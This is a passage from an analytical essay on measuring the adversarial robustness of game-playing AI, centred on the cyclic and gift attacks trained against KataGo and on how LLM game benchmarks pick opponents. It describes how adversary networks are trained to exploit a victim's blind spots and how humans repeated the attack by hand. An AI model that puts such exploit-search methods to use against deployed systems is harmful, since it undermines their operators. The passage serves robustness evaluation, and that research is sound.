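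After 750 GPU-days of training, Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary was winning more than half its games against the patched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it was winning more than 90%. The patched KataGo's robustness at this setting is therefore at most 750 GPU-days for p = 50% and at most 1,206 for p = 10%.

Nobody can calculate the minimum resources needed for a successful attack, because that would mean considering every possible training method, including those not yet invented. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the resources it used were enough. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a different method might have succeeded with the same resources or fewer. Exploitability instead measures how much an attacker can win, so a successful opponent gives a lower bound on it.

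One upper bound on robustness requires no experiment. A copy of a program wins half its games against the original, so for p = 50% the program's robustness is at most the amount of training the program received. If the attacker has the program's weights, making the copy requires no training, so the robustness is zero.

The limit on computation per move excludes some of the adversaries' most lopsided results. About half of an adversary's 600 visits per move use the victim's network, and the rest use its own, which needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. Each move therefore takes about as much computation as 306 of the victim's visits. This is less than the 512 or 4,096 visits that victims had in most tests, but far more than the single visit of a KataGo without search.

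Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. An evaluator with several adversaries uses the slowest rise. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues play the program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it is correcting its mistakes inefficiently.

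The original adversary won 97.3% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, which correspond to Elo leads of about 620 and 160 points. KataGo's search doubled about 11 times between those two settings, so each doubling reduced the adversary's lead by an average of about 40 points. In games between programs, a doubling adds about 148 points. The comparison is rough because a doubling may add less when the search is already deep, but the difference is large.

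A program can be robust by one definition and not by another. The gift attack becomes less effective as the victim searches more, so the victim had fairly good inference-compute robustness against it. But the attack took little compute to train and exploited mistakes by the victim that an amateur would avoid, so the victim did poorly by the other two definitions.

### What a report has to state

A win rate is hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised an adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, but they do not say how much KataGo searched. At 4,096 visits, the adversary fine-tuned against the December 2023 network won only 65% of its games.

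The table shows what a fuller record would contain, using the original cyclic adversary's games against KataGo at ten million visits.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Victim | Undefended KataGo checkpoint, weights fixed |
| Attacker's access | Gray-box |
| Starting network | Random weights |
| Training compute | 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 10% of the victim's |
| Victim's search | 10 million visits per move, 1,024 threads |
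| Adversary's search | 600 visits per move |
| Attack runs | One run produced this adversary |
| Result | 36 wins in 50 games, 95% interval 58–84% |
| Strength against others | Lost to a novice, about 17 kyu on KGS |

The reported training compute should include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that supplied the starting weights. The report should also say whether the figure is the compute actually used. Training Tseng and colleagues' first-round adversary took 703 GPU-days, but they report 238, their estimate of what it would have taken if they had run enough games in parallel. Training their transformer program took 1,247 GPU-days, and they report 563 because a faster number format would have saved the rest. These adjustments are reasonable for estimating the compute an attack needs, but someone planning a compute budget should know both figures.

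An adversary's training compute as a share of its victim's also depends on what counts as the victim's training. Tseng and colleagues put adversary 9's compute at 26% of victim 9's, where the victim's total includes the compute used to train all the adversaries it trained against. If the total included only the training of KataGo and the successive victims, the share would be about 33%.

A program's strength depends on its number of visits and on other search settings, such as the number of parallel threads. Tseng and colleagues subtracted 126 Elo points from one estimate of their transformer program's rating, about 2 points for each of the 63 extra threads it used. Settings in training can also differ from those in ordinary use. Midway through training, the adversary for the transformer program was winning about 14% more in its training games than in evaluation games. A report should therefore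 take its win rate from new games played with the victim's normal settings.

The interval for 36 wins in 50 games comes from asking which true win rates are compatible with that result. The lower limit is the win rate q at which 36 or more wins would occur 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(50, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(50 − k) = 0.025, for k from 36 to 50

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 games are wins. Solving this numerically gives a lower limit of 57.5%. The upper limit is the win rate at which 36 or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time, so the sum runs from k = 0 to 36 instead, and the answer is 83.8%.

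An adversary that wins 36 of 50 games is very likely to be the favourite, because an even match would produce 36 or more wins only 0.13% of the time. But 50 games are too few to distinguish a modest advantage from a very large one. If the adversary had won 720 of 1,000 games, the interval for its win rate would have been 69% to 75%.

A confidence interval on the win rate accounts only for chance in games between two fixed programs. Training the adversary again would produce a different one, perhaps much stronger or weaker, so researchers should report how many training runs they tried and include the ones that failed.

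Finally, the evaluator should check that the adversary is weak against other opponents, as Wang and colleagues did with amateurs, to rule out that it wins by playing better Go than the victim. This check matters most when the adversary uses more compute than the victim, as in the transformer experiment.

Evaluators should also look at how the adversary wins. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won games on 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards without using a cyclic or gift attack. They played ordinary Go as Black, and the komi probably favoured Black on these boards, since Black wins every game there when KataGo plays itself. Someone who saw only the win rate could have concluded that the attacks work on small boards.

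### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that one method, with one budget and starting point, did not find a way to win. In Tseng and colleagues' iterated training, for example, the adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against victims that adversary 9 later beat.

The adversaries in rounds 6 and 8 had trained for only about 300 GPU-days each, against victims with at most 16 visits. Stopping training early can hide a weakness because progress is often uneven. Tseng and colleagues planned to stop the adversary in round 7 after 200 million training steps, but its win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they continued training to 372 million.

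The choice of practice opponents also matters. In round 4, the adversary won only 3% to 5% of its games when it first played the final victim at 64 visits, and improved after the researchers restarted it against the same victim at 4 visits. The gift adversary's win rate collapsed when its victim went from 128 to 256 visits too soon, then recovered when the researchers reversed the change. If the researchers had stopped either run while the win rate was low, the defence could have looked successful.

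Tseng and colleagues doubt that victims 5, 6 and 8 had fewer weaknesses, because adversary 9 beat all three, but they accept that attacks on those victims may have been harder to find.

These results can give a rough idea of how much a failed run should change an evaluator's mind. Three of the nine runs did badly against victims that adversary 9 showed to be vulnerable, so suppose that a run misses an existing weakness a third of the time. An evaluator who starts out 80% sure that a program is vulnerable should be 57% sure after one failed run and 13% sure after three independent ones. But runs that use the same method and starting network are not independent, because they may all miss the same attack, so three such failures should change the estimate less.

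Researchers do not yet know how to choose a starting point for adversary training that makes success likely. Three of Tseng and colleagues' later adversaries learned attacks that also worked against deep search, and three did not. More training compute or a better starting network might explain the difference, but neither fits every case. The adversary for the May 2024 network and the adversary that passed on its first moves both started from late checkpoints and followed a similar curriculum, but only the former did well against deep search. Starting from KataGo's own network did not help either, as the adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

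A failed attack is more informative if the evaluator also tries several starting networks and runs the same method on a program known to be vulnerable. If the method fails there too, its failure against the defended program is weak evidence of robustness. The report should describe what the researchers tried and the result. For victim 9, it could say that an adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, instead of calling the victim robust at that setting.

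### Objections to testing the worst case

Some games have been solved or nearly solved, so not every practical program loses to something. This weakens the objection that finding an opponent that beats a program is no discovery. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that two-player limit poker is "essentially weakly solved", meaning that there is a known strategy so close to perfect that no opponent can win a meaningful amount from it. KataGo's developer also considers Go on an 8 by 8 board tentatively solved, though not rigorously.

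Weaknesses must exist on a full-size board, but Wang and colleagues point out that they could have been very hard to find. The team found one using only a fraction of KataGo's training compute. The objection still has some force, because no natural threshold separates an attack that takes little compute from one that takes a lot. The original adversary's 2,223 GPU-days amount to about six years on a single V100, which is little compared with KataGo's training but a lot for most individuals.

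Real opponents largely do not play this way in the ordinary games that people use KataGo to review. Large vulnerable rings are rare in those games, so the sampled score better reflects how the program performs against its usual opponents. The definition of human robustness allows for this by letting the evaluator choose the environment. But opponents can change how they play once they hear about a weakness. A member of Wang's team reported in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated the attack by hand against several versions of KataGo with a nine-stone handicap. The worst-case score therefore matters to anyone who lets strangers play a fixed program for a prize or a ranking.

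A more practical objection is that the search takes a lot of compute. Finding the original attack took thousands of GPU-days, and nine rounds of attack and defence took thousands more. Some of this compute is unavoidable, because an evaluator wants to estimate the least compute that a successful attack requires.

Evaluators can still save computation by fine-tuning an existing adversary, as Tseng and colleagues did against the May 2024 network, or by running a program on a few test positions, as Wu did with other Go programs. Tseng and colleagues also suggest boards of at least 13 by 13 for researchers who lack the resources for full-size games. These shortcuts work better for finding a weakness than for ruling one out. Test positions can only reveal weaknesses that the evaluator already suspects, and a fine-tuned adversary may refine an old attack instead of finding a new one.

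### Should KataGo be called superhuman?

"There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs" argues that a program shouldn't be called superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat it. The original title said that Go was no longer solved. The author changed it after commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for full-size Go.

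In the argument over whether a person or a computer had beaten KataGo, one commenter said the author's comparison with chess preparation is doubtful if the player can query a simulation of chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. The author answered that a computer can't give a player a winning reply to every possible move. Like a human coach, it can only supply an idea, which the player has to learn and apply to new positions.

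The author qualified this argument. If a computer discovered that two silly opening moves would make Carlsen play at random, a player who used them would not really have beaten him. Carrying out the cyclic attack takes more skill than that, but the author doubted that a generally weak player could exploit Carlsen as the cyclic adversary exploits KataGo.

Much of the dispute comes from using "superhuman" for two different claims. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because its rating is far above any person's, and the evidence for that is strong. KataGo does not meet Tseng and colleagues' stricter standard of human robustness, which requires a program to be consistently superhuman, with its worst performance better than a person's average performance.

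A report can avoid the ambiguity by naming the opponents. KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary even games, but a strong amateur who knows the cyclic attack has beaten it repeatedly. A reader told only one of these facts could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### How current game benchmarks choose opponents

Several public benchmarks now rank AI models by their results in games, and in most of them the entrants play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced the best known of these, Kaggle Game Arena, in August 2025. Every model plays every other, with over a hundred games planned for each pair. The first chess leaderboard used more than 40 games per pair, according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom (2025). OpenAI's o3 came first, with an estimated human rating of 1,686, and Grok 4 came second with 1,395.

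If two models split their games evenly, the 95% interval for either one's win rate is about 34% to 66% after 40 games and 40% to 60% after 100. More games would narrow the interval but could not reveal a weakness that no entrant exploits.

Game Arena has since added benchmarks for two-player no-limit poker and Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Google had also said it would add Go, but Kelly's update does not include it. The Werewolf leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of Elo. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) propose game-theoretic ratings for language models because redundant data can distort Elo-based rankings, much as copies of a player can. Better ratings still depend on the opponents in the data, and the models in Game Arena play one another.

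Google acknowledges that AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish would beat every frontier language model. Adding either to the pool would show how far the models are from the best play, but the program would still be a sampled opponent, because nobody built it to beat a particular entrant.

Other benchmarks choose opponents in similar ways. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) asks language models to write poker programs, which then compete in a six-player round robin. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyses about 38,000 matches involving 57 models, some against human players. It separates losses in play from games that end early through timeouts or repeated illegal moves, which distinguishes models that play badly from those that play well but unreliably. The results are more detailed, but they again cover only the opponents each model met.

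Opponents had more room to adapt in The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?*, a Kaggle contest held in summer 2026. For two months, each team could submit up to five programs a day to play the company's trading card game in continuous automated matches for a live ranking. A team could have revised its program to beat a rival near the top, but it had little reason to specialise in a single opponent because the ranking depended on results against the whole field.

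Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, instead play every entrant against one fixed poker program that approximates an equilibrium. They also adjust the results for luck, which gives the same statistical certainty with a tenth as many hands. Entrants are easy to compare because they all face the same opponent. But an equilibrium strategy limits its own losses without adapting to target the other player's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game.

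Results against the poker program Slumbot suggest how large the difference can be. GTO Wizard beat it by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 0.19 per hand. Lisý and Bowling's local best response, which used knowledge of Slumbot's strategy, won about 4 big blinds per hand against an older version, roughly 20 times as much. The two versions may differ in strength, so the ratio is only approximate.

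None of the published descriptions of these benchmarks includes an adversary trained against an individual entrant. The method used against KataGo would be difficult to transfer directly, because the original cyclic adversary played about a million training games, while Game Arena planned about a hundred for each pair of models. A benchmark could start with fewer games by freezing an entrant, having human experts study its games for a weakness, and then testing whether the weakness appears again in new games.
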